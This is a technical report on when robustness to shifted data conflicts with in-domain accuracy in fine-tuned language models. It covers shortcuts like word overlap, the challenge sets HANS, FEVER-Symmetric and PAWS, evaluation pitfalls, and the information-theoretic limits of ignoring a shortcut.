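# Robustness and in-domain accuracy in fine-tuned language models: when they conflict, and when suppressing selected features avoids the conflict

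## What are robustness and in-domain accuracy in a fine-tuned language model?

A fine-tuned language model is a neural network trained first on a very large body of general text, then on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its in-domain accuracy is the share of new examples from the same source as the labelled set that it answers correctly. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is how well it maintains that accuracy on examples from other sources.

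A model's robustness and in-domain accuracy can differ widely. In *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding unreliable cues in text classifiers, an ordinary fine-tuned model scored 84.6 percent on in-domain data and 9.5 percent on sentence pairs where one superficial cue points to the wrong answer. Researchers have devised many training methods that raise accuracy on examples like these pairs. But Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, observed that the leading methods of the time also lowered in-domain accuracy. The central question in this subject is whether that loss can be avoided.

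### Pretraining, fine-tuning and held-out tests

Pretraining, the first round of training, needs no human labels. BERT, the Google model used in much of the research on this question, learned by filling in masked words in running text and classifying whether one sentence directly followed another. To fine-tune it, an experimenter attaches a small classifier to the network's output and uses labelled examples to adjust the weights of both together, so that the right label becomes more probable. Much larger models go through the same two stages. The main difference, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, is that experimenters usually adjust only a small share of the weights, because adjusting all of them for each task is impractical.

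Researchers hold some of the labelled data out of training and use it as the test. For the MNLI corpus, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, released 392,702 sentence pairs for training and kept back another 40,000 for development and testing. Holding pairs out prevents a model from doing well by memorising the training pairs, but it can still do well by learning a rule that works only in this corpus. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, make this point about standard test sets in general, which are built in the same way as the training set and so measure only generalization within one distribution.

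"Out of distribution" is a broad term, and some of the changes it covers, such as new vocabulary and a new style, can be harmless. Williams and colleagues took text from ten genres and put only five of them, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls, in the training data. A model trained on those five scored 72.3 percent on the familiar genres and 72.1 percent on the unfamiliar ones. Utama and colleagues found no loss for BERT either, measuring 84.3 percent on familiar genres and 84.7 percent on new ones. Accuracy falls when a specific link between some feature of the text and the label held in training but no longer holds.

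### Shortcuts and task signal

A feature whose link can break in this way is a shortcut. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) defines shortcuts as correlations in the training data that may not hold when the model is in use. Its running example is a model that reads short biographies and predicts each person's occupation. The description of job duties is the task signal, meaning the content that is relevant to the right answer in every setting. Gender, which names and pronouns reveal, is the shortcut because it may correlate with occupation in the training data but not elsewhere.

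Their formal version makes clear what kind of shift is at issue. Write *Y* for the label, *T* for the task signal, *S* for the shortcut and *X* for the whole text. The data then follow

*P*(*Y*) · *P*(*S* | *Y*) · *P*(*T* | *Y*) · *P*(*X* | *T*, *S*)

and between training and test only the second factor, *P*(*S* | *Y*), may change. Nurses' duties stay the same and so does the way people write about them. What changes is how often the nurse in the text is a woman. (Real shifts are messier than this, of course, but the formula isolates the part that hurts.)

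A feature can correlate strongly with the label without being a shortcut. In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) give the example "The movie I saw last night is so excellent", where "excellent" predicts a positive label and also carries the meaning that makes the label correct. Removing the word would remove the information needed to classify the sentence. Some shortcuts also partly carry information the task needs. For example, a negation word can be a misleading cue, but the correct answer may still depend on it, which is not true of stray punctuation.

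A model may be unable to tell signal from shortcut using its training data alone. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic task with this problem. Every training example has two inputs and one answer, such as 3 and 7 with the answer 5, and fits both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second number." For 17 and 5, though, the first rule yields 19 and the second yields 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, the eight-billion-parameter model LLaMA 3.1 gave the first rule's answer on 65.3 percent of such test items and the second rule's answer on 34.7 percent. Either rule would have scored 100 percent on a held-out test built like the training data.

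In most natural datasets, a shortcut gives the right answer on all but a small minority of examples, which are too few to affect the training objective much.

### Three training sets and their challenge sets

To test whether a model relies on a shortcut, researchers build a challenge set, a test set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Three pairs of training and challenge sets appear throughout the literature.

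Each MNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model must classify whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither. To create the hypotheses, Williams and colleagues showed crowdworkers a premise and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. For example, the premise "You outwitted me" contradicts the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me."

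The shortcut is word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261, so a model that ignores grammar and answers "entailment" whenever the words match is right on 89 percent of them. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), so a second shortcut based on negation can classify most of those correctly without tracking who did what to whom.

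Their challenge set, HANS, consists of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Half are entailments and half are not, and the words match in all of them. One item reads:

- Premise: The doctor was paid by the actor.
- Hypothesis: The doctor paid the actor.

The premise does not entail the hypothesis, since the money went the other way. It would entail the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor". A model that interprets the passive correctly gets both pairs right. A model that matches words answers "entailment" to both, so it gets the second right without using the meaning. BERT behaved like the word-matching model: on passive sentences, it scored 100 percent when the hypothesis was true and 0 percent when the roles were reversed. A test set containing only pairs of the first kind would not reveal this failure, and MNLI is fairly close to such a test set.

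Human results suggest that HANS is not simply too hard. Three linguists averaged 97 percent on a sample of it. Crowdworkers averaged only 76 percent, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed items, whereas word-matching would produce much better results on the entailed ones. McCoy and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that BERT can tell subjects from objects in other tests. They think the model probably had the grammatical information already, but training on MNLI did little to encourage its use.

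**FEVER and FEVER-Symmetric.** FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which a model reads a claim and evidence from Wikipedia, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims, many of them altered versions of true ones. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not". The dataset's designers changed the interface to discourage this, with limited success. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83 percent of the time "did not" appeared in a training claim, the label was "refutes". A model can therefore use a claim's wording as a shortcut to the label. When the same researchers trained BERT on the claims alone, without the evidence, it reached 61.7 percent accuracy, compared with 33.3 percent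 for guessing.

The fix in FEVER-Symmetric is neat. Take this pair, which has the label "refutes":

- Claim: Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers.
- Evidence: He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons.

Schuster and colleagues wrote a second "refutes" pair with the facts reversed. Its claim is that Johnson played for the Lakers, and its invented evidence is "He played for the Giants and no other team." Swapping the evidence between the two claims gives two more pairs, both labeled "supports". Each claim now appears once with each label, so its wording doesn't help predict the label and the model has to use the evidence. They did this for 239 original pairs, giving 956 pairs in total.

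**QQP and PAWS.** Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, and the model must determine whether the two questions in each pair have the same meaning. New's *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives an example of a matching pair: "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer rewording of it. Here too, the shortcut is to rely on word overlap. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only around 1,000 QQP pairs with exactly the same words in a different order, and 80 percent of those were paraphrases. They generated many more pairs by swapping words and had people judge each one. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" share every word but have different meanings.

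Li and colleagues report ordinary fine-tuned BERT's scores on all three. The last column gives the approximate score of a model that always follows the shortcut.

| Training data | In-domain accuracy (%) | Challenge set | Accuracy there (%) | Shortcut alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | HANS | 62.4 | 50 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | FEVER-Symmetric (version 1) | 55.1 | 50 |
| QQP | 91.0 | PAWS (Quora part) | 33.5 | 31 |

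The last column is needed to interpret the others. On both PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric, the fine-tuned model scores only a few points higher than its shortcut alone would. Only about 31 percent of the PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "same question" would score about 31 percent. The fine-tuned model's 33.5 percent on PAWS therefore doesn't indicate a worse failure than its 55.1 percent on FEVER-Symmetric.

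The problem persists in models newer and larger than BERT. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed or scrambled words that people need to solve language-understanding problems, and found the same shortcut pattern in all eight large language models it examined. Matton and colleagues list behaviours of current models that fit the definition, such as favouring option A in multiple-choice questions and agreeing with the user. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 on medical cases, some of which came with a suggested diagnosis that was right 70 percent of the time. At test time the model scored 65.8 percent on cases without a suggestion, and 37.0 percent when a misleading suggestion was added and the clinical evidence was unchanged.

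### Three things called robustness

So far, "robustness" has meant accuracy on data from a shifted distribution. Researchers also use the word in two other senses, and results about one sense don't necessarily hold for another.

Worst-group accuracy, one measure of robustness, is the lowest accuracy a model gets on any group of test examples. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) groups examples by which shortcuts disagree with the label, so *k* shortcuts give 2 to the power *k* groups. Worst-group accuracy can expose failures that an average hides. The BERT model in *UNMASK* scored 52.4 percent on HANS as a whole, close to chance, but only 9.5 percent on the non-entailed overlap pairs within HANS. Worst-group accuracy also needs no new data source, since an in-domain test set usually contains a few examples where a shortcut disagrees with the label.

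Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to make the model fail. Zhang, Wu and colleagues write that under a shift, the training and test distributions differ, whereas under an attack, each input *X* becomes *X* + δ, where δ is a perturbation that leaves the right answer unchanged. A typical attack on text might misspell a word or add a distracting sentence. The name PAWS can be confusing because the A stands for "adversaries", but its pairs form a fixed test set that isn't tailored to the model under test.

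The rest of this report is mainly about accuracy under shifted data. It also often discusses worst-group accuracy, because a challenge set like HANS consists largely of examples from the worst group. It covers attacks only where their theory or results are relevant to shifted data.

### What it would take to avoid the trade-off

The baseline is a pretrained model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on a training set. A method avoids the trade-off if, starting from the same model and data, it raises OOD accuracy above the baseline and keeps in-domain accuracy within noise of it. A method that improves accuracy on HANS but lowers it by three points on MNLI does not avoid the trade-off, however large the improvement.

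McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. In-domain accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two single runs is therefore within noise, but averaging over several runs makes it possible to detect smaller effects.

The noise is much larger on the challenge set. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor"), the same 100 models ranged from 0 to 66 percent. Scores also differ between laboratories. Utama and colleagues, Li and colleagues and *UNMASK* all put ordinary fine-tuned BERT between 84 and 85 percent on MNLI, but at 61.1, 62.4 and 52.4 percent respectively on HANS. The ten-point gap between the last two, with no special method involved, is larger than the seven-point gain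 on HANS that Utama and colleagues report in their abstract.

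## How often do the two conflict, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

In-domain and OOD accuracy rise together across most of the shifts researchers have measured. The exceptions come mostly from data where a cue that predicts the label in training points to the wrong label at test time, as HANS and similar challenge sets arrange on purpose. Nobody has a good estimate of how common the exceptions are in ordinary use, partly because a standard way of choosing which models to report hides them.

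### Accuracy on the line

The largest body of evidence is about images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out images from the same source as its training data and on images from a different source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. On most of the shifts they tried, the points rose along a nearly straight line, whereas a conflict between the two goals would have made them slope downward. For 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large photo-classification dataset, and tested on a later re-creation of it, the line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation in OOD accuracy. Training for longer, adding data or changing the size of the network changed both accuracies but kept the model on the line.

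The fit is tightest after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues pass each accuracy through the probit function, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve, which stretches out the differences near 0 and 100 percent. The fitted trend is then

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ *a* · Φ⁻¹(in-domain accuracy) + *b*

A model's effective robustness is its OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy this line predicts from its in-domain accuracy. Suppose *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0. A model with 84 percent in-domain accuracy should then have about 76 percent OOD accuracy. If it has 80 percent, its effective robustness is about 4 points.

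Effective robustness is useful, but it does not measure whether a method avoids the trade-off, which only the raw in-domain and OOD accuracies can show. For example, if a method lowers in-domain accuracy from 84 to 80 percent while OOD accuracy stays at 76 percent, the same line now predicts an OOD accuracy of only 72 percent. Effective robustness has risen by 4 points, although neither accuracy has improved. Conversely, a method that moves a model up the line improves both accuracies without increasing effective robustness.

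Miller and colleagues also prove that such a line appears in a simple setting. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and the inputs form a round Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ around the point *y*μ. The shift multiplies μ by α and σ by γ, and moves the mean in a random direction. For a linear classifier in *d* dimensions, the probit of accuracy after the shift is α/γ times the probit before it, with an error that shrinks like 1/√*d*. The random movement has little effect because, in many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the classifier's weight vector.

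The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the model. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can break down if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. A challenge set is closer to this adversarial case, since the designers of HANS chose sentences they expected a word-matching model to get wrong. A close linear fit on re-created photo datasets is therefore weak evidence that the relation holds for HANS.

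There were exceptions even among natural image shifts. Camelyon17 is a dataset of tissue samples in which a model must detect tumours, and its OOD test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95 percent in-domain accuracy scored from about 50 percent (chance) to 95 percent on images from the new hospital.

Fine-tuned image models give a similar picture for shifted data and a different one for attacks. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned 231 models with seven strategies, from training only the final classifier to adjusting every weight, and tested them repeatedly during training. On one photo dataset, ordinary accuracy climbed to about 90 percent within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on attacked images peaked at about 25 percent near step 400 and then fell to about 10. To test shifted data, they trained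 on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested on others, such as photographs. Here accuracy on the unseen styles rose with in-domain accuracy and then levelled off. Results about attacks therefore do not carry over automatically to shifted data. (The shift in this experiment was a change of style, though, with no cue deliberately reversed.)

### When the two move in opposite directions

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found a negative correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy on Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues saw scatter. They took ten pretrained networks that differed only in their random seed. For each network, they retrained the last layer from ten random starts, for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, further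 training slightly raised in-domain accuracy and lowered accuracy on the new hospital.

Those classifiers covered only a narrow range of in-domain scores, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers together, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range, and the slope became obvious. For some networks, as in-domain accuracy increased, OOD accuracy rose to a peak and then fell.

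To show how earlier studies had missed this, Teney and colleagues replotted their own results, keeping only the ordinarily trained classifiers that had completed all ten passes and pooling the ten networks. The slope disappeared, leaving a vertical streak of models with similar in-domain accuracy and very different OOD accuracy. Many benchmarks recommend a rule with the same effect: keep the version of each model that has the best in-domain validation score. This rule discards every model that gave up some in-domain accuracy for robustness, so the remaining models can't show a trade-off even if there is one. In one image benchmark they criticise, the two accuracies showed no correlation, but all the methods compared had in-domain scores of 98 to 99 percent.

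They found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets. In one, a text dataset, a very small BERT sorted the abstracts of scientific preprints into 172 categories, and the OOD abstracts came from a different period. They also reread the tables in an earlier paper and found a clear inverse pattern on three benchmarks for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging entailment that MNLI poses. The same paper's question-answering results, which involved milder shifts, had a positive correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features is also enough to turn the correlation negative.

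The figure of four out of five may not hold more generally, because it comes from datasets that researchers already use to study OOD failure, and Teney and colleagues say that the frequency is hard to estimate. A downward slope shows a conflict only for one way of training on one dataset, and doesn't prove that no model can do well both in-domain and OOD. On Camelyon17, for example, methods that build in extra knowledge about the task beat both the best in-domain score and the best OOD score in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

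### What the language benchmarks add

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) looked for the same relation across a range of language tasks in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, which introduced BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks, each with one training dataset and three OOD test sets. They had noticed that some popular OOD tests pose little difficulty. When T5-large, a Google language model, was trained on Amazon product reviews, it scored 90.9 percent on held-out Amazon reviews and 92.7 percent on IMDb film reviews, but 47.4 percent on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a model. Because they favoured test sets that caused large drops, BOSS is a demanding test but cannot be used to estimate how often large drops occur.

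The researchers varied model size and the number of training steps, examples and adjustable weights to get models with a range of in-domain scores.

| Task | What happens to OOD performance as in-domain performance rises |
|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Rises in a straight line |
| Finding names in text | Rises in a straight line |
| Detecting toxic comments | Mostly rises in a straight line, but falls on one test set |
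| Finding answers in a passage | Rises slowly, then quickly |
| NLI | Mainly falls, then rises |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that weaker models get better at MNLI by learning cues such as word overlap, which hurts them on other datasets, and that stronger models then learn the task itself. If so, the same task could involve a conflict for a weak model but not for a strong one. The evidence for this is thin. In the example they plot, with training on MNLI and testing on another dataset, ANLI, accuracy falls and then rises but stays between about 28 and 38 percent. Guessing among the three possible labels would give about 33 percent.

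Toxicity detection got steadily worse on one test set, AdvCivil, which was made by altering comments until a model misclassified them. This shift was also designed to fool models.

They also compared ordinary fine-tuning with five methods meant to improve robustness. Only FreeLB, which trains on slightly perturbed versions of the input's internal representation, helped on more than half of the datasets. Its results differ by task in a way that matters here:

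- On toxicity detection, FreeLB raised accuracy on AdvCivil from 57.5 to 63.6 percent and lowered in-domain accuracy from 87.2 to 85.6.
- On NLI, it raised accuracy on a set of legal contracts from 37.1 to 40.9 percent, and in-domain accuracy went up slightly too, from 89.4 to 89.8.

The same method can therefore face the trade-off on one task but not on another. But the comparison may be flawed. Yuan and colleagues say they ran the methods on T5-base, yet in the June 2023 version of their paper, the sentiment scores for ordinary fine-tuning match, to two decimal places, the scores reported elsewhere in the paper for the larger T5-large. If the baseline was T5-large, the methods were at a disadvantage because they were compared with a larger model.

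In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked what raises OOD performance beyond what in-domain performance predicts. Their 14 datasets cover NLI, sentiment analysis and finding answers in a passage. They trained each model on subsets of different sizes, plotted OOD against in-domain performance, and compared models with equal in-domain performance. This also measures effective robustness, but with one model's curve in place of the fitted line.

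None of the three changes they tried helped everywhere:

- Larger versions of BERT had higher average effective robustness on sentiment analysis, but not on the other two tasks.
- Pretraining on more text, up to a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), helped on sentiment analysis and NLI, but not on question answering.
- Phrasing the task as a natural-language prompt during fine-tuning helped only with little data. The benefit was gone by about 1,000 examples for NLI and about 130 for sentiment.

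The averages also hide individual failures. When Liu and colleagues trained models on SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, and tested them on whole IMDb reviews, larger models had lower effective robustness. Their in-domain accuracy rose, but their accuracy on the long reviews did not change. This is disappointing, but it isn't a trade-off, because neither accuracy fell.

### Comparing fine-tuning with prompting

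In-context learning is an alternative to fine-tuning in which the user puts a few labelled examples into the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights. On BOSS, fine-tuned T5 scored 89.4 percent on MNLI and 36.2 on ANLI, while OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, given examples in its prompt, scored 68.1 and 49.5. This suggests that choosing between the two methods involves a trade-off between in-domain accuracy and robustness, although the models' different sizes or pretraining data could also explain the gap.

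Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, removed those differences. They used seven OPT language models, which range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and share the same pretraining data. They gave each approach 16 labelled examples and repeated everything with ten different samples. For models that learned from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, the OOD test was the word-overlap part of HANS.

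At 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on HANS by 11 points after RTE and by 8 points after MNLI. At 30 billion, the two were within 2 points of each other. Many of the larger fine-tuned models did as well on HANS as in-domain, or better. So fine-tuning does not inevitably produce a less robust model than prompting does, and the apparent advantage of prompting in comparisons like the one on BOSS may come from the bigger model. (Their third training set, QQP, settled nothing, because most models there did worse than a constant guess.)

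Sixteen examples are very few. With up to 128, the smallest models improved in-domain but still did poorly on HANS, while the larger models improved on both. This fits the suggestion that conflict is mostly a problem for weaker models, although 128 examples is still a tiny fraction of the full MNLI training set.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on large language models compares methods more often than it measures how robustness relates to in-domain accuracy. The most direct measurement comes from Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2, an open model family with up to 32 billion parameters, on 128 or fewer examples from MNLI or from SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. They tested each model in-domain and on seven OOD sets at many points during training.

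Their question was whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one OOD set also does so on another. For each OOD set *d* they fitted a curve *f* that predicts the OOD score from the in-domain score, and computed what was left over at each point *t* in training:

*e*(*d*, *t*) = OOD score on *d* at *t* − *f*(in-domain score at *t*)

They then correlated these leftovers between pairs of test sets and found no overall pattern. The same pair could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the results more regular. If robustness were a single quality that a model has more or less of, the correlations should have been positive throughout.

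The plain scores are just as uneven. After training on SNLI, the 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 96.1 percent in-domain and 86.0 percent on MNLI, but only 58.8 on HANS and 49.7 on PAWS, where guessing gives 50. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored higher in-domain (98.0), on HANS (66.7) and on PAWS (69.6), but 16 points lower than OPT on a set of science questions. Which model looks more robust therefore depends on the test set.

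The experiment is weaker evidence about fine-tuning at full scale. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's counts for MNLI imply that a random sample of 128 training pairs contains about one with complete word overlap, so these models had almost no chance to learn that exact shortcut from the fine-tuning data. Their scores were also unstable. The largest OLMo 2 averaged 87.4 percent on MNLI over three runs, with a spread of 12 points.

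Both scores rose together with a newer method, Bayesian-LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and represents uncertainty about their values. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports the highest accuracy of the methods it compares on the in-domain set, which contains elementary science questions, and on five of six shifted sets. The largest OOD gain over the next-best method was 1.5 points, on questions about health. The shifted sets differ in subject matter and difficulty but don't deliberately reverse a shortcut, so the result is evidence that the two scores rise together under this kind of shift.

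### What can mislead

McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 BERT models with different random seeds. On in-domain examples, any two of the models gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average. But their accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent on one of the six categories in HANS, which accounted for almost all of the variation in their HANS scores. In this category, the premise does not entail the hypothesis, and the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not appear in it as an unbroken string.

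A good result from a lucky seed can therefore be mistaken for a better method. Some of these models also scored 50 points higher than others on the hardest category while staying within 1.2 points of them on MNLI, so BERT can be more robust on HANS, at least up to that level, with almost no loss of in-domain accuracy. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such models, and their MNLI scores don't distinguish them from the rest.

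Test sets also introduce sampling error. Two BERT runs differ on about 7 percent of the 9,815 MNLI development examples, so a gap of less than about half a point between them could be due to which examples are in the set. FEVER-Symmetric has only 956 pairs, so a score near 55 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

**Tuning on the challenge set.** Mosbach and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which checkpoint, or version of a model from a training run, to report. Only the largest OPT models did well on HANS when the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best in-domain score, but smaller models did well too when they chose by HANS score instead. With selection by HANS score, seven of ten runs of the 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on RTE scored at least as high on HANS as in-domain.

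This choice takes very little data. Fifty random examples from the challenge set were enough to separate good checkpoints from bad ones, and scores on those 50 had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set. A paper can therefore report a large robustness gain that comes partly from a small amount of tuning on the test data. Using 50 labelled examples from the new distribution is reasonable when they exist, but the baseline should have them too, and the final score should come from other examples.

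There is a tension with the advice from Teney and colleagues, because choosing a checkpoint by its in-domain score can hide a trade-off, but choosing by its challenge-set score inflates measured robustness. Reporting both scores throughout training avoids both problems, since readers can see how much accuracy or robustness each choice would give up.

Challenge sets can add new difficulties, so a low score on HANS may not reflect only how heavily a model relies on word overlap. To check this, Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, collected pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80 percent of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. They then trained two models on MNLI and compared them on these pairs and on HANS.

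| Model | HANS, entailment (%) | HANS, non-entailment (%) | MNLI high overlap, entailment (%) | MNLI high overlap, non-entailment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with the same basic design as BERT, appears to depend heavily on overlap when tested on HANS but hardly at all when tested on MNLI. The results differ because changing the right answer while holding overlap fixed always changes something else too. In HANS, the other changes include passives and sentences such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which are rare in MNLI. A model can fail on these because it relies on overlap or because it never learned how "probably" affects entailment, and the HANS score doesn't separate the two causes.

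The MNLI pairs come from the training distribution, where other shortcuts, such as a mismatch in negation, still work, so 93.6 percent can't be taken as the true figure. HANS probably exaggerates the reliance on overlap, while the MNLI subset probably understates it. Together they at least show that BERT-base relies on overlap more than RoBERTa-large does.

The opposite error, using tests that are not really out of distribution, is also common. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, evaluated more than 20 models and concluded that some out-of-domain tests provide no information about robustness. Tests of specific skills and sets of slightly edited examples still exposed large gaps, and making models bigger did not close them.

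*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a study of how much a fine-tuned model's accuracy changes when its instructions are reworded. Models trained on many prompt templates looked strong when tested on those templates, but this was nearly an in-domain test, and much of their advantage came from having already seen the wording. Tasks and templates held out of training provided a harder and more informative test.

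It may be impossible to know which test data is new to a large language model. Yuan and colleagues warn that pretraining text could include the supposedly OOD test sets, which would raise scores through memorization. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods for detecting this overlap in OPT and OLMo 2, and the results were mostly inconclusive.

### What a claim of "no trade-off" should report

These problems suggest a minimum for anyone who claims that a method improves robustness without costing in-domain accuracy:

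- Both raw accuracies for the method and for the baseline, with the same effort spent on tuning each. A figure for effective robustness can't replace them.
- Several runs of each, with the average and the spread, and the largest in-domain loss that the results leave open. "No significant difference" over three runs is weak evidence, because so few runs can easily miss a loss of half a point.
- The data used to choose checkpoints and settings. If that included challenge examples, the baseline needs the same ones, and the final test needs different ones.
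- Scores on more than one OOD set, separated by label or group.
- Accuracy on in-domain examples where the shortcut fails, as a check on whether a challenge-set score reflects the shortcut or some unfamiliar construction.
- Both accuracies over the course of training, including checkpoints that are not the best in-domain.
- For a large language model, whatever the experimenters know about whether the test sets were in its pretraining data.

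## When is a loss of in-domain accuracy unavoidable?

A loss of in-domain accuracy is unavoidable when the shortcut carries information about the label that the task signal lacks, and that information is strong enough to change some answers. On test data from the same source as the training data, any model that ignores the shortcut then gets some examples wrong that a model using it would get right. If the task signal outweighs the shortcut on every example, a model can ignore the shortcut without losing accuracy.

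Both results follow from the setting of Matton and colleagues introduced earlier, where only the link between shortcut and label can change. The task signal and the shortcut are also independent given the label there. For example, among nurses' biographies, the job duties look the same whether the nurse is a man or a woman.

### The best predictor that ignores the shortcut

A shortcut-invariant predictor has the same expected error whatever the link between shortcut and label. Many useless predictors qualify, including one that answers "50 percent" to everything, so the fair comparison is with the best of them. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, proved that the best one is the probability of the label given the task signal alone. Write *Y* for the label (0 or 1), *T* for the task signal and *t* for its value in a particular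 text. The predictor is then

*q*(*t*) = *P*(*Y* = 1 | *T* = *t*)

The argument uses an imaginary dataset in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated, so *q* is the best predictor of any kind. Changing the link between shortcut and label doesn't affect how *T* relates to *Y*, so *q* has the same expected error on every version of the data, which makes it invariant. Any other invariant predictor also has the same expected error on the training data as on the imaginary data. Since none can beat *q* on the imaginary data, none can beat it on the training data.

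### How the shortcut shifts a prediction

Now take a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly. Its output *m*(*t*, *s*) is the true probability that *Y* = 1 given both the task signal *t* and the shortcut value *s*. Because the two are independent given the label, Bayes' rule simply multiplies the odds from the task signal by a factor for the shortcut. In log-odds, where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the multiplication becomes a sum:

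logit *m*(*t*, *s*) = logit *q*(*t*) + λ(*s*)

λ(*s*) = log [ *P*(*S* = *s* | *Y* = 1) / *P*(*S* = *s* | *Y* = 0) ]

Here *S* is the shortcut, and the probabilities inside λ come from the training data. The term λ(*s*) is positive if the shortcut value *s* is more common with label 1, negative if it is more common with label 0, and zero if it is equally common with both.

Suppose that 90 percent of the nurses and 10 percent of the surgeons in a training set are women, and that "nurse" is label 1. Then λ(woman) is log 9, or about 2.2, and λ(man) is about −2.2. The model adds 2.2 to the log-odds of "nurse" for every woman, whether her biography describes changing dressings or performing heart surgery. (Matton and colleagues use this regularity to correct a trained model's predictions.)

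### The cost in log loss

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the true label, averaged over examples. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) derives the lowest value it can take: the conditional entropy *H*, which is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the inputs are known. The best predictor that sees both features reaches *H*(*Y* | *T*, *S*), and the best invariant predictor reaches *H*(*Y* | *T*). Their difference is the price of ignoring the shortcut:

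*H*(*Y* | *T*) − *H*(*Y* | *T*, *S*) = *I*(*Y*; *S* | *T*)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is the extra information the shortcut gives about the label when the task signal is already known. *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning* (2023) notes that this is zero only if the label and the feature are independent given the other features. Ignoring a shortcut that predicts the label at all will therefore almost always increase log loss.

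The unavoidable loss also can't exceed *H*(*Y* | *T*), because a shortcut can't supply more information about the label than the task signal leaves missing. On a task where the content nearly always determines the answer, this loss is small however strong the shortcut is.

### The cost in accuracy

Accuracy depends only on whether the log-odds are above or below zero. Ignoring the shortcut changes an answer only when λ(*s*) has the opposite sign to logit *q*(*t*) and a larger magnitude. On all other examples, the shortcut affects the model's confidence but not its answer.

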